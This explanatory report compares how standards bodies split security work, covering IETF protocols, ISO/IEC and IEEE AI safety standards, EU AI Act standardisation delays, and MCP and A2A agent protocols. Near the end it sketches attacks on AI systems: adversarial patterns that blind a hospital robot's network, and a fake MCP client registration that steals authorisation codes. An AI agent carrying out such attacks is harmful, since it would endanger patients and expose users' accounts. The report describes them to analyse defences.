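The archives record what people wrote, who objected and how long agreement took, but they are incomplete. The cookie subgroup did much of its early work in conference calls and on a private mailing list. The W3C has moved nearly all its discussion from email to the code-sharing site GitHub. Some IETF groups have done the same, and McQuistin and colleagues did not analyse discussions held there. The report from the IAB's 2021 workshop on analysing IETF data lists topics that need further work.

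A protection that nobody proposed leaves no record in the archives. Route leaks are well documented because engineers argued about them for years. The flaw behind the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi went unnoticed for thirteen years, and a search for disputes in the archives would probably have missed it. Counts of emails and delays are therefore better evidence of conflicts of interest than of connections that no group noticed, so the incentive explanation is easier to document than the structural one, regardless of which accounts for more neglect.

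The archives could support a more direct test of outside review. The IETF keeps every numbered version of a draft and publishes the Security Directorate's reviews. Researchers could compare the versions before and after each review to see how often the authors changed the protocol itself and how often they only added a warning. They could also see how often a reviewer raised a problem that belonged to another group, and whether that group ever took it up. Neither Simcoe nor McQuistin and colleagues made this comparison.

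## Comparing the cases: structure or incentives

One way to test the structural explanation is to compare protections that involved several groups with protections that did not, and see which came sooner and which people used. The four case histories supply seven protections, and three other protocols fill gaps in that record. HTTPS spread even though it depended on several kinds of organisation. One working group wrote every version of TLS but changed its method for TLS 1.3. IPv6 has spread slowly even though it is not a security feature.

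### HTTPS

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, had no encryption when the IETF published version 1.0 in 1996, so anyone on the path could read or alter a page. Netscape was developing SSL, which encrypts a connection between two computers, mainly to protect HTTP. The IETF took SSL over, renamed it TLS and published it in 1999. HTTPS, which is HTTP sent over TLS, followed in 2000. TLS encrypts whatever passes through it, so HTTP hardly had to change.

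To secure its website, the hospital needs a certificate from a certificate authority as well as the specification. Browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust, and the IETF controls neither group. For about fifteen years, HTTPS protected little besides payments, where card industry rules required it. Certificates cost up to hundreds of dollars a year, according to the Internet Health Report, and Bucknall and colleagues cite research that found installation too complex even for experts. A hospital that stayed on HTTP saved money and lost almost nothing, while its patients bore the risk.

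Three things changed within about fourteen months. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened in December 2015. The hospital's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value to publish on the site. Once Let's Encrypt has checked that the value is there, it issues the certificate for free. Software then renews the certificate automatically. The US government required federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning users about HTTP pages that asked for sensitive information such as passwords, as Threatpost reported.

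Chrome used HTTPS for 30% to 45% of page loads in 2015 and for 95% to 99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). On desktop, the share had passed half by November 2016 (Google, 2016), so the new browser warnings cannot explain the first part of the rise. Let's Encrypt, by then open for eleven months, may explain some of it. It had issued 100 million certificates by June 2017, and W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL certificate authority* puts it on 60.5% of all websites. The three changes made HTTPS cheaper and HTTP less attractive to site owners, but did not reduce the number of organisations involved.

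HTTPS growth then levelled off. In August 2023, 5% to 10% of traffic still used HTTP, according to 9to5Google (2023). Thompson and colleagues found that most of the remaining HTTP traffic in 2025 went to private addresses. Many home routers, for example, have a settings page at 192.168.0.1. Because many households use the same address, no certificate authority can establish who owns it. On public sites, HTTPS carried nearly 97% of Chrome's page loads on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

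Browsers stop a secure page from fetching insecure content, so a manufacturer whose setup page had to contact a customer's router kept that page on HTTP, without the protection of HTTPS. Chrome's developers solved this by letting a secure page contact local devices once the user agrees.

Browser makers can close such gaps because every website depends on browsers, but no organisation has comparable power over DNSSEC or BGP. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all its users for permission before opening an insecure connection to a public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). In December Google gave all websites just over three months to stop relying on one type of certificate authority key. After 15 March 2027, users who visit a site that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning (Google, *Keeping HTTPS Connections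 Safe in Chrome*, 2026).

### TLS 1.3

The IETF remained responsible for TLS but changed how it developed the standard. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) describes the approach up to version 1.2 as "design-release-break-patch". The IETF's TLS group published a version, researchers attacked it, and the group repaired it.

In 2006, for example, TLS 1.1 added a defence against attackers who learned about encrypted text from how long a server took to reject a bad message. The TLS working group knew that small timing differences remained but believed nobody could exploit them. In 2013 Paterson and a colleague did so. In 2009 researchers found that an attacker could open a connection to a server, send some text and then splice a victim's connection onto it, so the server attributed the attacker's text to the victim. The group fixed this by tying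 the two connections together, but in 2014 another team defeated the fix by adding a third, resumed connection. As with the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, one group had written all the parts and missed how they interacted.

For TLS 1.3, the group published drafts from April 2014 and welcomed attempts to break them. The thesis *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* calls this "analysis-prior-to-deployment". Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, a program that searches the possible sequences of messages for one that breaks a stated property. The draft passed, but the researchers found an attack when they added a feature the group was planning, which would let a server ask for a user's identity after the connection had opened.

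Suppose Ana's laptop resumes a connection to a dishonest website, which at the same time resumes its own connection to the hospital. When the website asks Ana to prove her identity, it can pass her proof on to the hospital and log in as Ana. The researchers reported the flaw to the group, and draft 11 introduced the feature with the flaw fixed. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018.

Single ownership cannot explain the improvement, because the same group had owned the earlier versions. The tools for analysing protocols had matured since 2008, and researchers could now publish papers about a draft as well as about a broken standard. Competition also pushed the group to speed up TLS after Google designed a faster way to set up secure connections for its own protocol, QUIC, in 2013. Version 1.3 needs one exchange of messages before a browser can send data, where version 1.2 normally needed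 two. Websites therefore get faster connections along with the extra security, saving a tenth of a second on each new connection if a message takes that long to go out and back.

Not every company wanted the new design. In earlier versions, a bank could read its own internal traffic by giving a monitoring device a copy of its server's long-term key. TLS 1.3 uses temporary keys for each connection, so a copy of the long-term key no longer decrypts the traffic. An employee of BITS, a financial industry body, raised the problem in an exchange partly reproduced in TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*, but the group kept its design.

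### IPv6

By 1990 engineers could see that the internet would run out of addresses. IPv4, the version then in use, has about 4.3 billion. In 1994 the IETF settled on a successor with far longer addresses, IPv6, and it published the specification in December 1998. Huston (2025) recalls in *Whatever happened to IPv6?* that nobody in the early 1990s imagined the move would take more than five years.

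A device that uses only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to run both. IPv6 is no faster, more versatile or more secure than IPv4, according to APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024). Software developers had little reason to support IPv6 until computers did, computer makers had little reason to until internet providers did, and providers had little reason to until there was software to use it. Early methods of carrying IPv6 across IPv4 networks made things worse, with one failing in 20% to 30% of connections and another in about 40%.

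Operators could also install a substitute, network address translation, on their own. It lets many devices share one IPv4 address, and by 2024 some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion addresses. Some IETF participants disliked it so much that they resisted standardising its behaviour, fearing that a standard would make it respectable. Products then behaved inconsistently, which made software harder to write. The omission came from engineers' views on how the internet ought to work, not from a narrow charter or an unwilling payer.

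IPv6 reached 1% of Google's users in October 2012 and 2% in September 2013, according to the Internet Society's *IPv6 Deployment Hits 2%, Keeps Growing* (2013). Growth picked up when 4G phone networks removed the extra cost of running both versions. APNIC, which measures users differently, found 17.4% at the start of 2018 and just over a third in 2024. Google's figure reached about half in April 2026 (Michaelson, *Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026). APNIC's trend line reaches 100% in late 2045.

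IPv6's share of traffic is lower. At AMS-IX, a large exchange point in Amsterdam, IPv6 carried only about 8% of traffic in 2025, according to *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025). In China, where the state promotes IPv6, 77% of internet users had it by December 2025, up from 49% five years earlier, but IPv6 carried only 34% of traffic. *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026) gives shares of 71% on mobile networks and 32% on fixed ones. As with HTTPS, much of the growth comes from a few large companies. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* finds IPv6 on more than half of the website hosts it measured, mainly because big hosting and cloud companies turned it on.

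The slow spread of BGPsec and DNSSEC is weak evidence that standards bodies neglect safety in particular, because IPv6, which is not a security protocol, also stalled while network operators waited for one another to adopt it.

### Writing the specification

The table below lists the ten protections and protocols. The second column gives the number of groups whose work had to fit together before a stable text existed, and the third lists outside organisations that each protection or protocol also depends on.

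| Feature | Groups | Outside bodies | First attack or proposal, and stable text | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin validation (routing) | 1 | Address registries | 1997, 2013 | 16 |
| BGPsec | 2 | Address registries | 1997, 2017 | 20 |
| Route leak marks | 3 | None | 2011, 2022 | 11 |
| DNSSEC | 1 at a time | Domain registries, registrars, ICANN | 1990, 2005 | 15 |
| DMARC | 2, one already closed | Makers of mailing-list software | 2004, 2012 | 8 |
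| Key tying the Wi-Fi login to the connection | 2 | Wi-Fi Alliance | 2002, 2004 | 2.5 |
| Protected Wi-Fi disconnection messages | 1 | Wi-Fi Alliance | 2002, 2009 | 7 |
| HTTPS | 1 | Browser makers, certificate authorities | 1996, 2000 | 4 |
| TLS 1.3 | 1 | None | 2014, 2018 | 4 |
| IPv6 | 1 | Address registries | 1990, 1998 | 8 |

The median time is 9.5 years for the four features that needed several groups and 7.5 for the six that needed one. This supports the structural explanation only weakly, since both medians become 8 if HTTPS is counted as needing several groups because of the browser makers and certificate authorities. The times also depend on the starting date. Origin validation took sixteen years from the first proposals, but under seven from the creation of the group that wrote its specification.

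The case histories are better evidence than the medians because they show what caused particular delays. At some point, work on BGPsec, on the fix for route leaks, and on the rule joining SPF and DKIM to the From line was delayed because no group could take on the whole problem. Deciding who should do the work would probably have shortened all three delays.

But single groups also left out protections, as one IEEE group did in WEP. The TLS group shipped a defence that it knew was incomplete. On Wi-Fi, the protection that one group owned took longer than the one that needed two groups.

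### Getting people to use it

In the next table, a feature is in wide use if it covers about half of its intended users, sites or addresses, or if new products must include it.

| Feature | Years from stable text to wide use | Who pays | Who gains | What moved adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin validation | 13, counting signed addresses only | Address holders, networks that check | Address holders, once others check | Checks that ask little of routers |
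| BGPsec | Not yet, after 9 | Every network on a path | The same networks, if all of them sign | Nothing so far |
| Route leak marks | Not yet, after 4 | Networks that install them | Largely their neighbours | A few exchange points |
| DNSSEC | Not yet, after 21 | Domain holders, registries, resolver operators | Users | Providers that check for all customers, registries that pay or automate |
| DMARC | 1 for mail providers, 12 for bulk senders | Senders, mail providers, mailing lists | Impersonated companies, mail providers | Google's and Yahoo's rules |
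| Key tying the Wi-Fi login to the connection | 0, since products shipped from a draft | Manufacturers | Buyers, and manufacturers through sales | Business customers |
| Protected Wi-Fi disconnection messages | 11 | Manufacturers | Users, who seldom notice | A certification rule |
| HTTPS | 16 | Websites | Mainly visitors | Free certificates, warnings, government rules |
| TLS 1.3 | Under 5 | Websites, browser makers | The same companies, through speed | Faster connections |
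| IPv6 | 27 | Networks, websites | Everyone, later | 4G networks, state programmes |

DMARC (among mail providers), the Wi-Fi key and TLS 1.3 all spread within five years. In each case the companies that did the work gained from it quickly. Two of the three needed several groups, but so did BGPsec and the route leak marks, which few networks use. Whether those who do the work also benefit from it therefore separates fast features from slow ones fairly well, while the number of groups does not.

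Anyone filling in the columns on costs and benefits already knows which features succeeded, which makes the pattern look tidier than it is. Predictions made before the outcome was known are more convincing. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) reported interviews in which email administrators said that publishing SPF, DKIM or DMARC records mainly protected other services' users. It concluded that the protocols would struggle to reach a critical mass without outside enforcement or incentives. Google and Yahoo supplied that enforcement in 2024.

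Others had described the same obstacle in routing and DNS. *A Novel Cyber-Insurance for Internet Security* (2011) named DNSSEC and S-BGP as technologies that might stall for lack of early adopters. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) compared the problem to a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together, so a hunter who expects the others to chase hares does better to chase one too.

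Waiting can be the better choice even when others adopt. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* simulates a case in which a US Defense Department network does nothing but gains protection when its provider, Cogent, turns on path security.

### Where each explanation held

Organisation theory and economics made different predictions for some combinations of structure and incentives, and the cases include several of these.

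Two groups had to agree on the Wi-Fi key, and manufacturers stood to gain from it immediately. The text appeared quickly, and products came out before it was final. Under the structural explanation, we would expect the key to have been omitted or deferred.

For BGPsec, the IETF gave scattered work to a single working group, SIDR, but the costs of adoption stayed the same. Structure explains why SIDR was able to produce the specification, while incentives explain why networks did not use it.

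Google's and Yahoo's 2024 email rules showed what happens when powerful customers impose a requirement while the standards groups stay the same. DMARC use rose, as the incentive explanation predicted. DMARC's incompatibility with mailing lists remained, as the structural explanation predicted, although DKIM2 may yet resolve it.

These results suggest that structure matters most while a specification is being written and incentives matter most afterwards, but each also affects the other stage. Incentives affected the writing when patents helped to end MARID and when competition from QUIC pushed the TLS group to act. Structure affected adoption when registries for generic domains had to wait for ICANN's approval before automating DNSSEC.

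### Famous failures and quiet successes

Seven protocols are too few for reliable statistics, and four of them became well known largely because they went wrong. Selecting cases that failed can make structure appear to cause failures when it does not. Suppose standards bodies produce 300 features that span more than one group and 100 that do not, and 10% of each kind fail. A historian who collects failures will find 30 that spanned groups and 10 that did not, and may conclude that spanning groups is dangerous, although both kinds are equally likely to fail.

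Fewer histories are written about cross-group features that succeed than about those that fail. One success is Server Name Indication, with which a browser opening a secure connection normally tells the server which site it wants, so thousands of HTTPS sites can share one address. Browsers, web servers and TLS all had to change together to support it, and it now works so routinely that few people outside the field have heard of it. No one has counted how many cross-group features have succeeded like this, so the failure rate is unknown.

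The sample may also be biased against the structural explanation. Neither the tables nor the archives include protections that nobody proposed, and protections are most likely to go unproposed in the gaps between groups.

### A study that could settle the question

A better test would select threats without regard to their outcomes. Researchers could, for example, take every threat that the IETF's security reviewers raised over several years. Without knowing the outcomes, they would record how many groups would have to change their text to address each threat, how many parties would have to install the protection, and whether the first adopter would benefit. Other researchers would then trace each threat for ten years and note whether the protection was missing, postponed or unused. Comparing threats with similar costs and benefits but different numbers of groups would isolate the effect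 of structure.

If bodies neglected half of the cross-group protections and 35% of the others, the study would need about 170 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Researchers could find threats that nobody raised at the time by working backwards from later attacks to the specifications that allowed them. They could also compare progress on the same protection before and after the IETF merged, closed or rechartered a group.

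## How ISO/IEC and the IEEE divide AI safety among committees

Several committees are now writing safety standards for AI. Most of these standards describe how to build, test or manage an AI system rather than define a protocol, and one company can apply several of them to the same product. A manufacturer that notices a gap between two standards can therefore close it in its own product without waiting for other manufacturers to change theirs. However, no standard requires manufacturers to look for such gaps, so they may go unnoticed.

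Suppose a robot carries medicines along a hospital's corridors, and a neural network, software that learns from examples, stops it when the camera images show someone in the way. Several committees write standards that affect whether the robot stops.

### SC 42 and its partners

JTC 1 created its AI subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017. The subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects. SC 42's five working groups cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. The data group deals with the quality of training data, such as the images used to train a robot's network. The trustworthiness group covers topics including robustness, bias and whether people can understand a system's decisions.

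SC 42 also shares joint groups with other committees. By September 2025 it had six active joint groups and five working groups of its own.

| Subject of the joint group | Partner | Begun | Position in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | SC 40, IT governance | 2018 | Closed in 2022 after publishing guidance |
| Testing | SC 7, software engineering | Proposed in 2021 | Writing a series on testing AI |
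| Health | ISO/TC 215, health informatics | 2022 | Planning two documents |
| Functional safety | IEC SC 65A | 2023 | Drafting requirements |
| Language processing | ISO/TC 37, language and terminology | 2024 | Drafting two documents |
| Checking and certification | ISO's committee on conformity assessment | 2024 or 2025 | New |
| Finance | ISO/TC 68, financial services | 2024 or 2025 | New |

SC 42 makes its other connections through more than 85 liaisons, including one with the IEEE. According to ISO's page for the subcommittee, a liaison lets one committee read the other's documents but does not commit either to act.

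### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as the robot's automatic stop, working correctly when needed. IEC subcommittee 65A maintains the general standard, IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail. At the third of its four levels, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. Testing alone cannot establish this, because engineers would need about 30 million hours (3,400 years) of testing without a failure to be 95% confident.

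For ordinary software, engineers also rely on strict design methods, such as tracing each part of the program to a written requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from its training data. A useful standard therefore needs both SC 42's knowledge of AI and SC 65A's knowledge of safety.

SC 42 gave the subject to its trustworthiness group in April 2020 and invited SC 65A to comment a year later. The resulting technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as the robot's camera system; conventional safeguards around a machine that AI controls, such as a bumper that cuts the motor; and the use of AI to design safety functions.

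In 2023 the two subcommittees formed a joint group to turn this material into a series of requirements called TS 22440. The first part covers the same three uses, and engineers should apply it together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. In its 2025 plan, SC 42 expected the draft ballots within a year and publication within three, so the requirements could appear as late as 2028, eight years after the project began.

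The division of work is only a possible cause of this deferral. The joint group did not exist for the first three years, which may have slowed the work. But committees also commonly publish a descriptive report before they set requirements in a new field, and in 2020 there were few proven engineering methods to require.

### Security and management systems

SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, is responsible for AI security, which has no joint group. In October 2019, SC 42 created a temporary group to work with SC 27. Meeting records show that SC 42 renewed such a group at five meetings from 2021 to 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). By 2025 the arrangement was an "enhanced liaison".

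SC 27 has two projects on AI, both still drafts in mid-2025. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27091 covers privacy. In 2023 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that standards bodies were producing ad hoc reports and guidance on AI threats, apparently because they knew too little about how well existing defences worked. If so, a joint group alone would not have solved the problem.

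The division of work is simpler for management standards, because SC 42's foundational group wrote the main one alone. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation that builds or uses AI to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess its risks and the effects of its systems, and audit itself. Outside auditors can certify the organisation under rules that SC 42 published in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006. The certificate covers the organisation, not its products, so the robot's manufacturer could hold one and still sell a robot that sometimes fails to detect a person.

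### One property across eight documents

Suppose someone sticks a printed pattern on a trolley that makes the robot's network mistake the nurse pushing the trolley for empty floor. Researchers call an input designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial example. Eight documents are relevant to this attack.

| Document | Written by | What it contributes | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | SC 42, foundational group | Defines robustness as keeping up performance in any circumstances | Vocabulary |
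| ISO/IEC 24029 series | SC 42, trustworthiness group | Methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | Sets no minimum robustness |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42, foundational group | Makes the organisation assess and treat its risks | Requirements for the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | SC 42 with SC 7 | Methods for testing AI systems | Partly in preparation |
| TR 5469 | SC 42, trustworthiness group | Describes safety risks and methods | None |
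| TS 22440 | SC 42 with SC 65A | Safety requirements, for use with other safety standards | Draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | SC 27 | Guidance on threats to AI | Draft in 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | European committee JTC 21 | Measures and tests against adversarial examples | Draft requirements |

The second part of the 24029 series covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sample tests. A program much simpler than a neural network might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and report a person if the total is above zero. An image of the nurse scores 0.9, and the weights, ignoring minus signs, add up to 30. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.02, the total can move by at most 0.6, so the program will still report a person. At 0.04 the total could move by 1.2, which could take it below zero, so detection is no longer guaranteed.

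That proof covers small changes spread over the whole image, so it does not apply to a printed pattern, which changes a few pixels completely. A safety engineer who relies on the proof has to know which attacks are realistic, but the people who know this are mainly security specialists in another committee. According to BSI, the British standards body, the proposal for TS 22440 includes only "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety.

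The European draft is the only document in the table that deals directly with adversarial examples and sets requirements for them. Its contents list, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), includes clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to these attacks, testing for them, and how much the tester should assume the attacker knows.

### Why Europe is writing its own standards

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, meaning systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21.

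*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, found that existing international standards work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. The robot's manufacturer might rank a collision by what a lawsuit would cost, while the Act is concerned with the injured patient. A document that contains only guidance also cannot support the legal presumption of conformity. The centre judged that ISO/IEC 42001 was not aligned with the Act in its objectives or approach, though European standards could reuse some of its clauses.

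This criticism is more about the purpose of the ISO/IEC texts than about the boundaries between committees. Merging SC 42 with SC 27 would not have changed whose risks ISO/IEC 42001 addresses.

The centre was worried, however, about the boundary between robustness and cybersecurity. In its account, robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while attacks that fool a model belong to cybersecurity. If the robot hits the nurse because dust on its lens hid her, the robustness standard applies, but the same collision falls under the cybersecurity standard if a printed pattern hid her. The centre therefore wanted the standards on cybersecurity, robustness and data quality to refer to one another, and the people writing them to coordinate closely.

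JTC 21 has one working group for cybersecurity. According to slides by Hallensleben (2025), the group collaborates with ENISA, the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, and the CEN-CENELEC committee on cybersecurity, JTC 13. JTC 21 is also preparing a report, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, that explains how its standards relate to one another. The report will contain no requirements, so it cannot close any gaps it identifies.

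### The European delays

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and they were due in August 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that by April of that year CEN-CENELEC expected them only in 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the exceptional measures adopted in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

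The cybersecurity draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management.

The EU has meanwhile postponed the obligations themselves. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned, and August 2028 as a second deadline. The Act originally set a later date for AI built into already regulated products than for stand-alone systems.

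*Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, by Adam Leon Smith, describes disputes among JTC 21's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith convenes SC 42's joint group on testing. In a separate article, he adds that the standards organisations had limited resources and a tight timetable, and that the law called for standards where no established practice existed. The Joint Research Centre also reported that members struggled to agree on new projects and their scope.

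The sources therefore directly support disagreement, short staffing and the difficulty of the subject as causes of delay. Neither source attributes the delay to the division of work among committees, although an argument over a standard's scope is partly about who should write what. The October 2025 measures also addressed the speed of drafting and did not change the boundaries between groups. Long delays happen in much narrower fields too. Smith's examples include the European cement standard, whose revision had taken more than a decade.

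Outsiders have had trouble following these disputes. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The IETF's open mailing lists show how groups passed the problem of route leaks to one another. JTC 21 has no comparable public record, so a similar episode there could go unnoticed.

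### The IEEE 7000 series

The IEEE divides its AI work by ethical concern, with a working group for each standard. IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. Other standards cover transparency (7001, 2021), privacy (7002, 2022), bias (7003, 2024) and fail-safe design (7009, 2024). IEEE 7001 grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, so a hospital robot could score well for investigators and badly for passing patients.

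When the hospital's robot makes an emergency stop, 7009 covers the stop and 7001 covers the record of why it happened. A manufacturer can satisfy both by having its engineers coordinate. If it adopts only 7009, however, the robot may stop safely but leave investigators no record of the cause. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* report on IEEE work found that several of the documents were highly relevant to the AI Act and that some covered gaps in other standards.

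The IEEE has also worked on messaging between agents, where different manufacturers have to agree on a standard. In 2005 it took in the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which had already written a message format for software agents. A more recent project, P3394, concerns an interface for agents built on large language models.

### Whether joint groups deliver

The main argument for dividing the work is expertise. In slides by SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, SC 42 writes general standards, and committees for health, finance or manufacturing build on them. An expert in neural networks may know little about brakes, and few hospital specialists could write a test for adversarial examples. Joint groups can also prevent competing rules. Without one, the robot's manufacturer might face different safety requirements from SC 42 and SC 65A. In Germany, the functional safety committee is responsible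 for TS 22440, so the work is reaching the specialists it needs. A joint ballot on it by SC 42, SC 65A and JTC 21 is also planned.

JTC 1 confirmed SC 42's first joint group in November 2018, and by April 2022 the group had published ISO/IEC 38507 and closed. That took about three and a half years, compared with just over three for ISO/IEC 42001 and almost four for TR 5469, each written by a single group. But 38507 is guidance for company boards, and agreeing on advice is easier than agreeing on requirements that products must meet.

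The newer joint groups have produced little so far. SC 42 published eight documents in the year to September 2025, and its plan lists all of them under subjects that its own working groups handle. Most of the joint groups had existed for three years or less, so it is too early to call this a failure. The groups also compete for the same people, and SC 42 listed overlapping calls and "call fatigue" among the problems of its growth.

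All of this evidence comes from the committees' own plans and records, which list what the committees started and published but seldom what they rejected. No known study compares joint groups with ordinary groups or liaisons on how quickly they finish or which protections they leave out.

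## Agent protocols run by industry

Agent protocols are the rules by which AI agents exchange messages with tools, services or other agents. Unlike the AI standards of ISO/IEC and the IEEE, they came from companies that released working software first. Eight people control the most widely used protocol, so it began with few of the internal boundaries that delayed the fix for route leaks, but they still left much of its security until later.

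### What MCP and A2A do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets an agent use outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools, each with a name and a description that the model can read. If Ana, the hospital doctor, asks an AI assistant to move a patient's appointment, the assistant requests the list of tools from the hospital's MCP server, and the model picks the one that changes appointments. The assistant sends the server that tool's name and the new time, and the server makes the change and reports back.

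A shared format saves work. Connecting 10 assistants to 50 tools would take 500 connectors if each pair needed its own. With MCP, developers add support once to each assistant and each tool, 60 times in all.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and another agent can then send it a task and follow the task's progress. The hospital's assistant could use A2A to ask an insurer's agent to approve a treatment, and the insurer's agent could use MCP to look up the patient's policy.

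*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists seven other agent protocols and projects, three of which share the initials ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab". MCP is well ahead of the others. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

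### Who decides

Under Model Context Protocol's published governance rules, six core maintainers steer the specification and meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both of Anthropic, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Only the leads can propose changes to the governance rules, which then need the approval of two-thirds of the core maintainers and of LF Projects, a company within the Linux Foundation. Anyone may propose a change to the specification through a process that Model Context Protocol (2025) announced eight months after the protocol's launch.

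In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation's charter caps its top tier, platinum, at eight members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Agentic AI Foundation*, Willison (2025) reports that founding platinum membership costs $350,000.

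Each platinum member appoints one person to the Governing Board, which controls the budget, and one to the Technical Committee, which reviews projects that want to join. Gold members share one board seat. Silver members have no seat on either body. They include the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, which SecurityBrief lists among the new members. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter.

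The foundation hosts MCP, but the maintainers decide what goes into the specification. The two overlap, since a lead maintainer chairs the Technical Committee and a core maintainer co-chairs it. Bucknall and colleagues compare these arrangements with the IETF's.

| | IETF | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | A committee of ten participants drawn at random | Lead maintainers choose the core maintainers |
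| How long leaders serve | Mostly two-year terms | No limit |
| Who can remove them | A recall committee, also drawn at random, by a three-quarters vote | Lead maintainers can remove core maintainers; contributors can remove no one |
| Who gives final approval | The IESG | The lead maintainers |

The IETF is less open in practice than these rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part, and the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of its drafts between 2010 and 2019. Bucknall and colleagues don't propose copying the IETF, but they point out that other Linux Foundation projects give outsiders more say. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, elect its steering committee, and the core maintainers of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, can remove their lead.

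Bucknall and colleagues find no abuse of power at MCP, but they warn that its leaders could reject a security feature that conflicted with their employers' interests. They also concede that a small team might be better able to prioritize security, because it can simply decide to do so.

### How MCP added authorisation

MCP launched without authorisation, the step in which a server decides what a requester may do. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol's designers had in mind a single application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop, connecting to a server program on the same computer. A program on a user's laptop can rely on the laptop's login, but a hospital server that anyone can reach over the internet cannot.

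In March 2025 MCP adopted OAuth, an IETF standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. The assistant sends Ana to an authorisation server, which checks her login. She approves the request, and the server sends a one-time code to the assistant's return address. The assistant exchanges the code for a token, which it includes in each request to the appointment system.

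The authorisation server has to know in advance which program is requesting access and where to send the authorisation code. Traditionally, a developer registers each program by hand. Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that MCP has to work between assistants and servers that have never connected before. Registering 100 assistants with 70,000 servers by hand would take seven million registrations.

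MCP used Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program registers itself when it first connects. Whoever runs the server must then tell honest programs from dishonest ones. For example, an attacker could register a program called "Hospital Assistant" with his own return address and send a user the link. If the user recognises the name and approves, the attacker receives the authorization code.

Many developers of MCP servers lacked the expertise to prevent this kind of attack. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, who tested only remote MCP servers that had authorisation and found a flaw in client registration in 96.6% of them. Some of the flaws let attackers intercept the codes, but the figure does not mean that attackers had exploited them.

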